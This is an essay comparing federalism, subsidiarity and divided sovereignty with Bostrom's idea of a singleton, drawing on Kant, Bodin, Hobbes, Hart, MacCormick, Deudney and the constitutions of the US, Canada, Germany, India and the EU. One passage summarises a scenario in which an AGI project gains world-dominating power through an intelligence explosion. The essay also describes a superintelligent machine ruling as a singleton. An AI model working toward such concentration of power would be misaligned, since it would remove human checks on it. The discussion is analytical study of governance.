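# Federalism, subsidiarity and layered sovereignty as models for diversity beneath a singleton

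## What a singleton is and why federal orders are compared with it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that no rival can displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to possible futures as different as a world parliament and a ruling machine. Federalism divides powers between common institutions (the center) and the governments or communities below them (the units). It is compared with a singleton to explore whether a singleton, if one came about, could leave markets, governments and cultures to run themselves. Nobody has ever observed a singleton, so the evidence has to come from smaller orders in which a center has accepted limits, mainly federal constitutions, the United Nations Security Council, and the European Union. The EU's treaties include the principle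 of subsidiarity, under which a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough.

### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a singleton's top agency two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, but a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

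The definition doesn't specify what kind of thing rules, so world government in the ordinary sense is only one kind of singleton. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also describes a singleton with no ruler. Suppose a moral code required its followers to favor one another over outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, holdouts would benefit from joining, and the code could spread to everyone. Bostrom would count the result as a singleton if the code were detailed enough to coordinate behavior across the world.

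All kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, and this is the main argument in their favor. Rival states may all prefer a world without an arms race and still run one, because none can trust the others to stop. Bostrom's other examples are a race to colonize space that uses up the resources found there, a state or small group that uses a technological lead to take nearly everything, and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a future nobody wants. These problems require very different amounts of control. To prevent arms races, a center has to inspect weapons but can ignore schools, religion and most commerce. Countering the evolutionary pressures would mean changing which ways of living give an advantage, and it is hard to see how a center could do that while leaving its units alone.

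### How one might come about

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of political organization from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That is fairly weak evidence, since the trend has never yet left one power without rivals. He expected surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a singleton form, and cryptography to hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. Once formed, a singleton might last forever if its security technology could stop internal challengers from emerging.

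*AGI and World Government*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026, describes a more specific route to a singleton, which makes the question less remote. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If its builders can control such a system, they must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is their own project's governing board. If AI progress then sped up sharply enough, in what the note calls an intelligence explosion, the project could soon hold systems far beyond anyone else's. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. It could then choose whether to hand power back. The argument depends mostly on the explosion being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, which Forethought thinks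 nobody can rule out on present evidence. A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could watch it and seize it, while a consortium of governments would face fewer outsiders able to threaten it. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and holds its recommendations, including an interim charter, only weakly. A project that got this far would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, quite possibly before anyone had settled what it owed to the governments beneath it.

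### Variety below, and what a bad singleton removes

A single agency at the top can leave room for diversity below it. Bostrom compares a singleton with a liberal democratic state, which contains many people and organizations with goals of their own, and he allows that the inhabitants or their representatives might set the singleton's aims. A superintelligent machine could stay almost out of sight, enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaving daily life alone. It might even increase diversity on purpose if that helped it achieve its goals, but it would then have reason to keep the diversity only while it was useful.

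He also warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy that is rigid, unimaginative and always expanding its powers. Some would be like that, but others might not. If he is right, federal history is weaker evidence than it first appears, because nearly all of it concerns institutions with human staff. These institutions may tend to grow because of careers, budgets and elections, which a machine would not have. The tendency may also have a more general cause, such as the convenience of settling a matter at whatever level has the power to settle it, in which case the history would still apply to machines.

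Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton might turn out bad, and a whole civilization with it. In a world of many states, a country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread there, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. He also mentions smaller drawbacks, including extra layers of administration and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power.

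As a remedy, he suggests in a parenthesis that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies. This would restore some of the correctives, since units could learn from each other's failures and people could move between them if the center let them. Rivalry among units would put pressure on their governments, but the agency above them would still have no competitor. A singleton that began well and turned bad could also abolish the variety it had protected as insurance against that change, unless something stopped it.

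### Kant's league of free states

This worry is much older than the term "singleton." Medieval writers had favored a single ruler for the world, and Dante's version placed kings beneath a monarch who was restrained only by his own satisfaction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts, Dante reasoned that a monarch who possessed everything would desire nothing more, and so would keep kings content within their own borders and at peace with one another.

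Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), proposed a league of free states instead. It would aim to end all war among its members and secure the freedom of each, but it could not legislate for them or coerce them. He objected to anything stronger partly on conceptual grounds. A state consists of a superior who makes laws and a people who obey them, so many nations inside one state would become one nation, and no separate nations would be left to hold rights against each other. He also objected on practical grounds that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become "a soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant preferred separate states to that, even though he thought their separation was itself a condition of war.

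Elsewhere in the essay, Kant supported a world state. He wrote that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Since they refuse, the league has to serve as a "negative surrogate" for the world republic. Scholars disagree about how to reconcile this with his warning about despotism. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), takes the warning as an objection only to a world state established by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads it as a rejection of colonialism. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), answers that Kant thought civil society had usually begun in violence, so whether a state is despotic must depend on how it governs, not on whether it was founded violently.

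On Fang's reading, even a world republic that peoples formed voluntarily would run a greater risk of despotism than an ordinary state, because it would lack two things that restrain rulers. One is a public that follows and debates affairs of state. People lose interest in decisions that are distant and abstract, and Fang cites research in which political participation falls as communities grow, though findings about ordinary communities may not hold for a whole planet. The other is foreign competition. A ruler who fears war needs wealth, which depends on enterprise, which in turn depends on freedom. Kant called the danger of war the only thing that still moderated despotism.

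Kant's argument is close to Bostrom's list of lost correctives, but most of Bostrom's correctives act after a state has failed. Kant describes an earlier effect, in which a ruler leaves people some freedom for fear of falling behind rival states. Both men were generalizing from a world in which every state had rivals, and nobody has been able to observe how a government behaves without them.

Fang points out that local self-government, the seemingly natural remedy for remoteness, would not help under Kant's own theory of sovereignty. In that theory, local governments have only the powers that the supreme authority grants them, and no constitution can authorize anyone to resist that authority. Federal constitutions try to give local governments powers of their own, which this theory rules out.

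### Unitary, devolved, federal and confederal orders

The usual ways of arranging a center and its units differ most in who can change the arrangement. In a unitary state such as France, the central government can create or abolish the subdivisions, which exercise only the powers it delegates. Under devolution, a unitary state lends lawmaking power to a regional parliament by statute, as the United Kingdom did in Northern Ireland from 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes a federation as having two levels of government that both act directly on citizens, typically with their powers divided by a constitution that neither level can alter alone. The United States is the standard example. A confederation has a weaker center that depends on its members, who may usually leave and can veto many decisions. The center's decisions bind the members' governments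 but do not apply directly to citizens.

The American states tried confederation before they adopted their present constitution, and found the central government too weak to enforce laws, provide for defense or secure trade between them. Kant's "federation" was, in modern terms, a loose confederation.

The difference between devolution and federation can go unnoticed for decades. Northern Ireland's parliament had legislated for half a century, including on law and order, when the violence known as the Troubles led London to take that power back. Torrance describes the events from the official papers in *Assuming full and direct responsibility*. On 22 March 1972 the British prime minister, Edward Heath, put his proposals to Brian Faulkner, his counterpart in Belfast, whose government decided to resign. Both Houses at Westminster then sat all night on a bill that moved every legislative and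 executive power to London, and Torrance counts three dissenting voices. The bill became law on 30 March, and the 51-year-old parliament stopped sitting the same day. A further Act abolished it in July 1973, according to the UK Parliament's *Sunningdale agreement*.

London did not need the consent of Northern Ireland's voters or parliament to impose direct rule. The 1972 Act was to lapse after a year unless Westminster extended it, but apart from a short-lived power-sharing executive, devolution did not return until 1998–99. The decision is defensible. Ulster Unionists dominated the government in Belfast, and an early draft of London's legislation would have brought the minority into it. A center that can revoke local power can therefore also use that ability to help people whom the local government excludes, but London alone decided whether to do so.

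The Center for the Study of Federalism calls the federal alternative "noncentralization", in which neither level can lose its share of authority without mutual consent. It describes devolution as a grant that the center does not normally rescind, though in 1972 the British government suspended Northern Ireland's parliament and imposed direct rule.

Westminster has since made Scotland a stronger promise. Under a part of the Scotland Act 1998 headed *Permanence of the Scottish Parliament and Scottish Government*, both bodies are permanent and can be abolished only by a decision of the Scottish people in a referendum. But the Act is an ordinary statute, and on the orthodox view of the British constitution a later Parliament could repeal the guarantee. The Act also preserves Westminster's power to make laws for Scotland, which has limited the Scottish Parliament even in devolved fields. Scottish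 Legal News' *New report examines what Supreme Court decisions mean for devolved law-making* describes how the UK Supreme Court blocked parts of Scottish bills on children's rights and local government because they would have altered the effect of future Westminster laws in Scotland. The guarantee of permanence may still hold in practice, but only for as long as breaking it openly would do a British government serious political harm.

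A federal guarantee is different in law. The United States Congress cannot close a state legislature by passing an act, however large the majority or grave the emergency. Doing so lawfully would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the states' approval. This removes the center's simplest way to gain power but leaves plenty of others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of federal courts that settle disputes over the boundary between central and state authority.

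Variety can also exist without a guarantee. The Center for the Study of Federalism distinguishes federations from empires with cultural home rule, of which it gives Rome and the Soviet Union as classic cases. In these empires, a central government with a near monopoly of power let different peoples keep much of their culture but kept them politically subservient. When they tried to turn cultural rights into political power, it responded with force and sometimes withdrew the rights. Bostrom's internal ecology of societies could be an arrangement of this kind. How constrained the central government is may depend largely on where power starts. Federations formed by independent states coming together, such as Switzerland and Australia, usually constrain it, whereas those created by a unitary state to hold itself together, such as India and Spain, usually leave it broad scope. A project that acquired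 world power first and shared it out later, as in Forethought's scenario, would resemble the second group.

Some of these arrangements fit Bostrom's definition more easily than others. A confederation whose members may leave could hardly prevent threats to its supremacy, so it would not be a singleton unless its members' values had converged. A unitary world state would be a singleton, with or without devolved parliaments. A world federation is harder to classify. Its center would have to be able to defeat every challenge to its supremacy, while its units held powers that the center could not lawfully remove. The center would also need control over the allocation of territory, although the US Congress, for example, cannot redraw a state's borders without that state's consent. Whether such an order is coherent depends on whether supreme authority can be divided, which political thinkers have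 disputed since at least the seventeenth century.

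## Whether supreme authority can be divided

The classic case for indivisible authority comes from two writers whose countries had fallen into civil war. Jean Bodin published his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, while Catholics and Huguenots were fighting over France. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he was convinced that peace would return only if the prince held absolute and indivisible power. Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the victors in the English Civil War executed their king. Both men thought that every state needs a final authority, and that only one person or body can hold it. If they were right, a world federation whose center and units each held powers the other could not take away would be unstable or incoherent, and one side would eventually turn out to be in charge.

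### Bodin and Hobbes

The argument against dividing supreme authority is that when two authorities give conflicting orders, someone has to settle the conflict, or they will fight. Whoever settles it is above them both. Two bodies cannot each be above the other, so only one can be supreme.

Bodin, in *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, the second of his six books, starts from the power to make binding law, which he calls the first attribute of sovereignty. If prince, nobles and people all shared it, he asks, who would be left to obey? He then considers a more careful division. The people appoint officials, control spending and grant pardons. The nobles make law, decide on war and levy taxes. A supreme magistrate receives everyone's homage and hears final appeals. Bodin thinks this division could never last, because each power could be used to obstruct the others. The nobles, as lawmakers,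 could forbid anyone to swear homage without their consent, and the magistrate could forbid those who had sworn it to obey anybody else. He concludes that only "an appeal to arms" would settle which of them was sovereign.

Bodin's evidence that dividing sovereignty leads to conflict is thin. He observes that Denmark had known no secure peace since its king began sharing power with the nobility. But France, which he insists was a pure monarchy, was in a civil war when he wrote.

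Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, explains more fully why the powers have to stay together. A sovereign who gives away command of the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, since nobody will enforce their judgments, and one who gives away the power to tax cannot pay the army. Hobbes also argues that if the law binds the sovereign, someone must judge whether the sovereign has broken it. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs a judge in turn, and the regress ends only with someone whom no law binds.

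Neither argument requires a king. Bodin accepts that a minority or a whole people can be sovereign, and he lets the sovereign delegate wide powers as long as it can take them back. He also believes that different religions can coexist in one commonwealth. Indivisible sovereignty therefore allows considerable variety, provided the sovereign has the right to end it, as Westminster did with Northern Ireland's parliament before 1972.

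### Austin and Calhoun

The English legal philosopher John Austin turned the argument into a claim about observable behavior. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. He held that laws are the sovereign's commands, backed by threats, so no law can limit the sovereign.

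The United States was an awkward case for Austin, because its constitution limits both Congress and the state legislatures. He looked for whoever could change the constitution, and concluded that the sovereign was the electorates of all the states, taken as one body. This preserves the theory but makes it less convincing, because that body hardly ever acts, and it is a stretch to say that Americans habitually obey it when they pay their taxes.

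John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician and defender of slavery, used the same premise to argue that sovereignty belonged instead to the people of each state. He told the Senate in 1833 that one might as well speak of half a square as of half a sovereignty. The people of each state had been sovereign before the constitution, he argued, and had ratified it separately. Since sovereignty could not be divided, they must have kept all of it and lent Washington only the use of certain powers. In his view, each state could therefore judge for itself whether Congress had gone too far, and could declare a federal law void within its borders. If the other states disagreed, they would have to amend the constitution to grant the disputed power. South Carolina had declared a federal tariff void in 1832. The crisis ended in a compromise in which Congress lowered the tariff but also authorized the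 president to use force.

Calhoun's opponent Daniel Webster held that the sovereign was a national democratic majority, as the political scientist Daniel Deudney recounts in *The Philadelphian system* (1995). So Austin, Calhoun and Webster each placed the one indivisible sovereign somewhere different under the same constitution. If every state had a sovereign that anyone could identify by watching who obeys whom, informed people should not have disagreed so widely. It seems more natural to say that the Civil War created an answer to where sovereignty lay than to say, as a defender of the theory could, that the war revealed one.

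### Authority delegated from below

Johannes Althusius, a German Calvinist jurist, had answered Bodin long before. In his *Politica* (1603), families and guilds join to form towns, towns form provinces, and provinces form a commonwealth, with each association handing over only what its members need to do in common. Althusius kept Bodin's indivisible sovereignty but gave it to the associated body as a whole. The prince only administers it, and officers acting for the body may resist or remove a prince who becomes a tyrant.

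Althusius argues that the parties to a dispute can settle it jointly as members, without a superior over them. Hobbes would ask what happens when a member refuses to accept the result. Althusius allows part of a realm to leave if the ruler persistently violates the fundamental laws. This is a partial answer, but it concedes that the realm may break up.

James Madison was less concerned to keep sovereignty in one piece. Opponents of the proposed American constitution complained that it turned a confederation into a single national government. In *Federalist* 39 (1788), Madison replied by testing it on five points, using "federal" for what this survey calls confederal:

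- **Ratification** was federal, because the people of each state decided separately and no national majority could bind a state that refused.
- **The source of the government's powers** was mixed. The people elected the House, the state legislatures chose the Senate, and the presidency drew on both.
- **The operation of those powers** was national, since federal laws applied directly to individuals.
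- **Their extent** was federal, because they covered only listed subjects and left the states "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over the rest.
- **Amendment** was mixed, as it required more than a national majority but less than the agreement of every state.

Madison concluded that the constitution was strictly neither national nor federal. He accepted that disputes need settling, and conceded that a tribunal set up under the general government would rule on the boundary between federal and state powers. He called such a tribunal essential "to prevent an appeal to the sword", which is almost Bodin's phrase. But he denied that this made the general government supreme, because the tribunal would have to decide impartially and by the constitution's rules. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether a court appointed by one party to the dispute can be impartial.

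Madison gave a second answer in *Federalist* 46, where he described the federal and state governments as "different agents and trustees of the people". On this view, a sovereign people can employ two governments without dividing its sovereignty, just as one person can hire both a lawyer and an accountant. *America's Relation to World Order* (2018) calls the resulting government a limited sovereign because it cannot determine the extent of its own powers, and attributes the unusual influence of American courts to this limit.

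Popular sovereignty keeps the single supreme authority but denies that it has to be a government. This largely fits Bodin's view that a state is popular where the people appoint officials and can remove them, whatever powers the officials hold. In practice, though, the people speak rarely, and only through procedures that someone else runs, so they cannot settle most disputes between the two governments that act for them. Calhoun and Webster could not agree on whether there was one people or one per state. Loughlin (2014), in *Constitutional pluralism*, argues from within orthodox legal theory that popular sovereignty identifies the source of a regime's authority and does not mean that the people stay sovereign once the regime is running. If so, popular sovereignty explains how two governments got their powers but not which should prevail when they conflict.

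### Law without a commander

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked Austin's account in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He writes in the chapter *The Variety of Laws* that little in any actual legal system corresponds to a supreme sovereign whom everyone habitually obeys. In the next chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, he argues that habit can't explain how authority passes from one lawmaker to the next. If a king whom people have obeyed for decades dies and his daughter issues her first order, nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying her. Yet the order is law at once, because people already accept a rule about who succeeds. Habit also can't explain why old statutes still bind after their maker and everyone who obeyed that maker have died.

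Hart also rejected the claim that a supreme lawmaker cannot be under legal limits. A constitution can limit a lawmaker by withholding a power, without an order from anyone higher up. A statute that exceeds the limit is then void, much as a will without the required witnesses is void. *The Foundations of a Legal System* replaces the commander with what Hart calls a rule of recognition, the practice by which officials agree on what counts as law. Such a rule can rank a constitution above statutes and statutes above custom, so that one source is supreme without any person or body having unlimited power.

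So Hart rejects the inference that whoever settles disputes is supreme. Elsewhere in the book he compares a final court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling stands even when it is wrong, but the scorer is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer liked, the players would be playing a different game. This seems right for ordinary times, but it depends on officials broadly sharing the rule. When officials in the center and in the units recognize different highest sources of law, as they did in the United States in 1861, they have no shared rule to appeal to.

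### Overlapping orders with no common superior

Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, questioned whether conflicts between authorities need settling at all. *Sovereignty in Conflict* (Besson, 2004) describes his 1992 lecture *Beyond the Sovereign State* as one of the first attempts in English-language legal philosophy to analyze the European Union without the concept of sovereignty. His book *Questioning Sovereignty* (1999) gives the full argument, which Loughlin sets out in stages.

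MacCormick defines law broadly, as any order of norms that institutions run. An order has a constitution once a reasonably self-sufficient set of rules empowers some bodies to make norms, others to carry them out and others to judge. These bodies can redefine their own powers, for instance when judges interpret the rules that empower them, so an order can develop beyond its origins. A university's constitution depends on the state, but an international church has its own, and neither church nor state has any compelling reason to treat the other as the source of its validity. Several such orders can accept each other as legitimate, each in its own sphere, with none above the rest. MacCormick thought this described the EU and its member states. In the chapter *On Sovereignty and Post-Sovereignty* (1999), he argues that one party can lose sovereignty without another gaining it.

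Some conflicts between authorities can stay unresolved indefinitely. A divorced Catholic may be single under civil law but married under Church law for life, because neither institution needs the other's agreement to act. But a country cannot be both at war and at peace with its neighbor, and a soldier given two incompatible orders has to disobey one of them. Bodin's examples of war, taxes and allegiance mostly involve conflicts that must be settled, so his first premise seems true for them but false as a general rule.

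Loughlin thinks MacCormick's argument fails at an earlier step. The Mafia would also have a constitution under so broad a definition, and nothing guarantees mutual respect between a state and a church, since the state may refuse to recognize the church or ban it. Loughlin distinguishes authority, a government's right to be obeyed, from power, its ability to compel obedience. Sovereignty, he argues, concerns authority and includes the right to determine the scope of one's own powers. In his view it cannot be split among governments, so talk of "divided" or "pooled" sovereignty is incoherent. Authority depends on who people believe has the right to rule them, and Loughlin thinks Europeans still believe their own states do. He adds that MacCormick came to prefer what MacCormick called pluralism under international law, which places the EU and its members within a common legal framework and so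 gives up the more radical claim.

The last point is a fair criticism. The charge of incoherence is weaker, because Loughlin defines sovereignty as a principle of unity, and a definition cannot show that every working political order contains such a principle. His appeal to loyalty could also count against him, since people in federations are often loyal to two governments at once. He may still be right about how long questions can be left open. *Beyond the post-sovereign state?* (2019) reports that governments and voters in Europe have been reasserting claims to sovereignty since the 1992 Maastricht Treaty.

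### Deudney's union of mutual restraint

Deudney is more interested in how to stop anyone from gaining the power to impose a final decision than in who has the right to make it. He describes the United States from 1787 to 1861 as a type of order that the usual theories leave out. Its founders feared both anarchy, meaning war among the states, and hierarchy, meaning a domestic despot who had ended such wars. Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for the alternative. A Carnegie Council review of his later book *Bounding Power* defines negarchy as an order that depends primarily on mutual restraints.

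In Deudney's view, the early American union was neither a full state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of independent states, because its members had too little autonomy. Madison called the states' equal votes in the Senate an instrument for preserving their remaining sovereignty, and multiple vetoes kept a bare majority from doing as it pleased. The people were sovereign but did not govern from day to day.

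The division of authority depended on arms as well as votes. Madison estimated in *Federalist* 46 that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, against state militias of nearly half a million. But the militias could not always be relied on to keep order. When indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in 1786, the state's militia refused to suppress them, and the resulting alarm increased support for a stronger union.

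Deudney rejects the assumption behind Bodin's first premise, that without a superior the parties must end up fighting. If each can block the others and none can conquer them, they have reason to bargain. For decades Congress bargained over slavery by admitting free and slave states in pairs, which kept the Senate balanced. Then Minnesota and Oregon entered one after the other as free states, and Southern leaders came to think they could not recover their position unless the country expanded into the Caribbean.

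The Civil War ended the system, much as Bodin would have predicted. But the union had lasted more than seventy years by then, and its institutions had got through disputes over banks, tariffs and territory without a general war. It also had unusual advantages, including an ocean between it and the European powers and a large frontier for people who wanted land. The restraints protected only the parties to the bargain. They protected slavery in the states that practiced it and did little for the Native American nations in the path of expansion. The case is some evidence that divided authority can work, but it is limited, because the arrangement held while the parties preferred compromise to fighting, and constitutional doctrine could not preserve it once they no longer did.

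### Legal and factual supremacy

Bostrom defines a singleton by what the top agency is able to do, which in Loughlin's terms is power, not authority. A singleton could therefore operate under a constitution that reserved powers to its units and gave it no lawful way to take them back. It would remain a singleton as long as it would win if it broke the rules. Hart's work shows that such limits make sense as law, but they might not hold in practice. On that point, Hobbes's remarks about armies, money and courts are harder to answer than his regress argument, because they concern what the holder of one kind of power can use it to seize.

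The top agency might consist of several bodies, such as a world assembly, an executive and a court, each able to block the others. Disagreement among them would usually lead to inaction, which doesn't require any one of them to be sovereign, although Bodin would insist that one must be. Bostrom's use of "agency" is loose enough to cover this arrangement, since he would count even a population of separate cultures that had converged on the same values. Deadlock could disqualify it, because an agency that could not act while a rival was arming could not reliably prevent threats. It could also be disqualified if its parts commanded separate forces and used them against each other, because there would no longer be a single agency.

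Sharing supreme authority between the top and the units is harder to reconcile with the definition of a singleton. If the units share only legal authority and the center holds all the decisive force, the order is a singleton with a constitution. If the units keep enough combined force to defeat the center, as Madison expected the state militias could, the center cannot prevent internal threats and the order is not a singleton. One could still call it a singleton by following Austin and treating the center and units together as one top agency made of several bodies. That works only if they have a way of reaching decisions that all of them will carry out, which the American union lacked in 1861.

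Some units would fall in between, unable to win but able to make a takeover very difficult. A center facing them might be sure of remaining supreme but unable to tax a province without wrecking it first. Bostrom does not specify how easily a singleton must be able to get its way, so his definition leaves this case open. This case may matter most for diversity, because the units' independence would not depend only on the center's good faith.

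A world order on Deudney's model would probably not count as a singleton, because its purpose is to keep anyone from becoming supreme. It might still provide some of the benefits that make a singleton attractive. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig presents the problem of nuclear war as a choice between an authoritative world state and Deudney's combination of mutual restraint, internal balancing and strong arms control institutions. If the second could stop an arms race, people who want a singleton mainly for that purpose would not need one.

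## How constitutions list and assign powers

Most drafters who want to limit a central government do so by listing subjects of legislation. They have to decide whose powers to list, which level of government gets everything left off the list (the residual powers), and whose law prevails when both levels have legislated on the same subject. The United States, Canada, Germany and India have each settled these points differently.

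### Four federal constitutions

The United States Constitution lists the federal government's powers and leaves the rest unnamed. Article I, Section 8 allows Congress to coin money, set up post offices, declare war, regulate commerce among the states and do a dozen or so other things. The Tenth Amendment reserves the remaining powers to the states or the people. Congress therefore needs a listed power for every law it passes, while a state can regulate schools without one. This arrangement meant the drafters did not have to foresee every subject of government. But the states' share depends on how broadly the federal list is interpreted, and the last item on that list covers all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the others.

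Canada's founders planned their federation during the American Civil War, which several of them blamed partly on a weak central government. They listed federal and provincial powers separately and gave the remainder to the federal government. Section 91 of the 1867 Act (Department of Justice Canada, *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*) lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on anything not assigned exclusively to the provinces. But the provinces' list includes "property and civil rights", and the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, Canada's final court of appeal until 1949, read that phrase as all-encompassing. As *Peace, Order, and Good Government* explains, whatever fell under the provincial list came out of the federal remainder, so courts rarely used the remainder to uphold a federal law. A government's residual power is therefore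 small if courts read the other government's list broadly enough. The Library of Parliament (2019) warns that reading the Canadian lists is usually not enough to tell which government has authority over a field.

Germany's Basic Law of 1949 leaves unlisted powers to the states, or Länder, but the federal lists are long. Article 73 lists exclusive federal subjects such as defense, currency and citizenship. Article 74 lists concurrent ones, including most civil and criminal law, on which a Land may legislate only as long as and to the extent that the federation has not. The federation has legislated on most of them, so the Länder make their own law mainly on schools, culture, policing and local government. They have more influence over how federal laws are applied, because their officials carry out most of them. Since 2006 the Länder have also been able to depart from federal law on a few subjects,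 such as hunting and nature conservation.

India's constitution sets out powers in three lists, one for the Union, one for the states and one for both, which originally had more than two hundred entries in total. Lighthouses are on the Union's list, and betting is on the states'. The Union holds any power not listed, and its law normally prevails on shared subjects. This detail settles many small questions, but a long state list has not made the states secure. The upper house can let the national parliament legislate on a state subject for a year at a time if two-thirds of the members voting agree. Parliament can also redraw a state's borders by ordinary law after asking the state legislature for its views. In 2014 it created Telangana from part of Andhra Pradesh, although the state's legislature had rejected the bill.

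### The European Union's categories

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU may act only within the powers, or "competences", that its member states have given it by treaty. All other powers stay with the member states. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU), a second treaty, sorts most of the EU's competences into three categories.

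| Category | Examples | What member states may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive (Article 3) | Customs union, trade policy, monetary policy for the euro area | Legislate only with the EU's authorization or to carry out its acts |
| Shared (Article 4) | Internal market, environment, transport, energy, consumer protection | Legislate where the EU has not |
| Supporting (Article 6) | Health, culture, education, tourism | Keep their own laws, which the EU may support but not harmonize |

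The exclusive category is strict. Constantinos Lycourgos, a judge at the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gives an example in the court's *EUnited in Diversity III* (2025). A member state may not, on its own authority, ban imports of farm produce from outside the EU, even when the labels systematically break EU rules.

In a shared field, an EU law displaces national law, and members can legislate again if the EU repeals it. A protocol to the treaties limits this effect to the matters that the EU law governs, so a directive on drinking water does not displace national law on the rest of environmental policy. How much members can still decide also depends on whether the EU has set a minimum or a complete standard. The working time directive requires at least four weeks of paid leave a year. In 2019, as Lycourgos recounts, the court held that a country granting more than four weeks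 acts outside EU law for the extra days. In research, space policy and development aid, EU action does not displace national action.

These categories limit the EU less than they seem to. Spieker's *Competence Confusions* (2025) describes them as clarifying rather than constraining, because none of Articles 2 to 6 TFEU authorizes a law. Every EU law needs a legal basis in another treaty article, and that article's definition of the power sets the real limit.

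### Subjects and purposes

A power to coin money is defined by its subject, so its holder may pursue any monetary policy but may not use the power to run hospitals. A power to establish an internal market is instead defined by its purpose. Davies (2015), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the Shadow of Purposive Competence*, points out that a purely purposive power restricts the goal but not the subject matter or the breadth of the effects. The EU's most important power of this kind comes from Article 114 TFEU, which allows it to harmonize national laws for the "establishment and functioning of the internal market".

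The EU's tobacco rules show how such a power extends into a field that the members thought they had kept. The EU has used Article 114 to require health warnings on packets and to ban menthol cigarettes, even though public health is largely a national matter. De Witte (2025) explains the reasoning in *Internal market legislation as European public policy*. National rules on cigarettes differed, and manufacturers had to adapt to each country's, which made trade harder. A common rule removes that obstacle whatever its content, so lawmakers may choose the content to protect health. The same reasoning works wherever national laws differ and the difference affects someone's business. Davies lists culture, criminal law, planning and animal welfare among the fields that the court's case law has opened in this way.

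The purpose does set some limit. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising, which Weatherill's *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011) identifies as the first harmonization measure it had ever struck down. A law under Article 114 has to remove obstacles to movement or appreciable distortions of competition, and banning advertisements on café ashtrays did neither. But the test concerns only whether a measure helps the market, and a measure can do that a little while changing something else a great deal. Davies notes the odd result that a directive reorganizing healthcare in order to improve it would have no legal basis, but one with the same effects could be lawful if it served free movement.

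De Witte doesn't think the EU is overstepping. Article 114 itself requires a high level of protection for health, safety, consumers and the environment, so the treaty's drafters knew that market laws would involve such choices. This is a good answer for tobacco but a less convincing one for the Commission's proposal to regulate lobbying on behalf of foreign governments as a cross-border service, where De Witte himself calls the market argument a thin veil over the aim of resisting foreign interference. Davies objects instead that a fixed purpose leaves legislators to debate how to reach a goal they can no longer reject.

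Hungary has brought the conflict between subject and purpose to the court by challenging the European Media Freedom Act of 2024, which protects media independence under Article 114. According to the case summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Hungary argues that the act does not really govern the economic side of media services and belongs under culture, where the EU may not harmonize. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the campaign group Liberties (2026) prepared an observation on it.

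### One task drafted two ways

Suppose a center's only task is to prevent weapons that could kill millions of people. Its founders might define the power by subject: "The center may make laws on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons capable of killing a million people." Or they might define it by purpose: "The center may take all measures needed to prevent anyone from obtaining a weapon capable of killing a million people."

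The first wording covers trade in such weapons and the laboratories that make or test them. It would probably not cover a vaccine laboratory that grows a dangerous virus, unless the founders added a list of pathogens. Schools and private messages fall outside it, although a published bomb design might count as a matter concerning weapons. This wording leaves most of life beyond the center's power, along with some dangers. For example, someone could order harmless-looking fragments of DNA by mail and assemble a virus from them, without handling anything on the list until the work was nearly finished.

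The second wording closes that gap but allows much more. Any laboratory able to synthesize DNA could produce a weapon, so the center may license hospitals and universities and vet their staff. It may track sales of ordinary laboratory equipment and the payments for it. It may decide which students study microbiology and what their textbooks leave out. If it concludes that apocalyptic sects are the most likely to attempt mass murder, it has an argument for supervising what their children learn. Since plotters communicate secretly and nobody knows in advance who they are, it may want to read everyone's messages. Each measure could be a sincere attempt to carry out the task, and the only limit in the text is the word "needed".

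Davies suggests that the EU could treat creating a market as a project with an end. Preventing people from building weapons has no end, because someone could always try to build one later.

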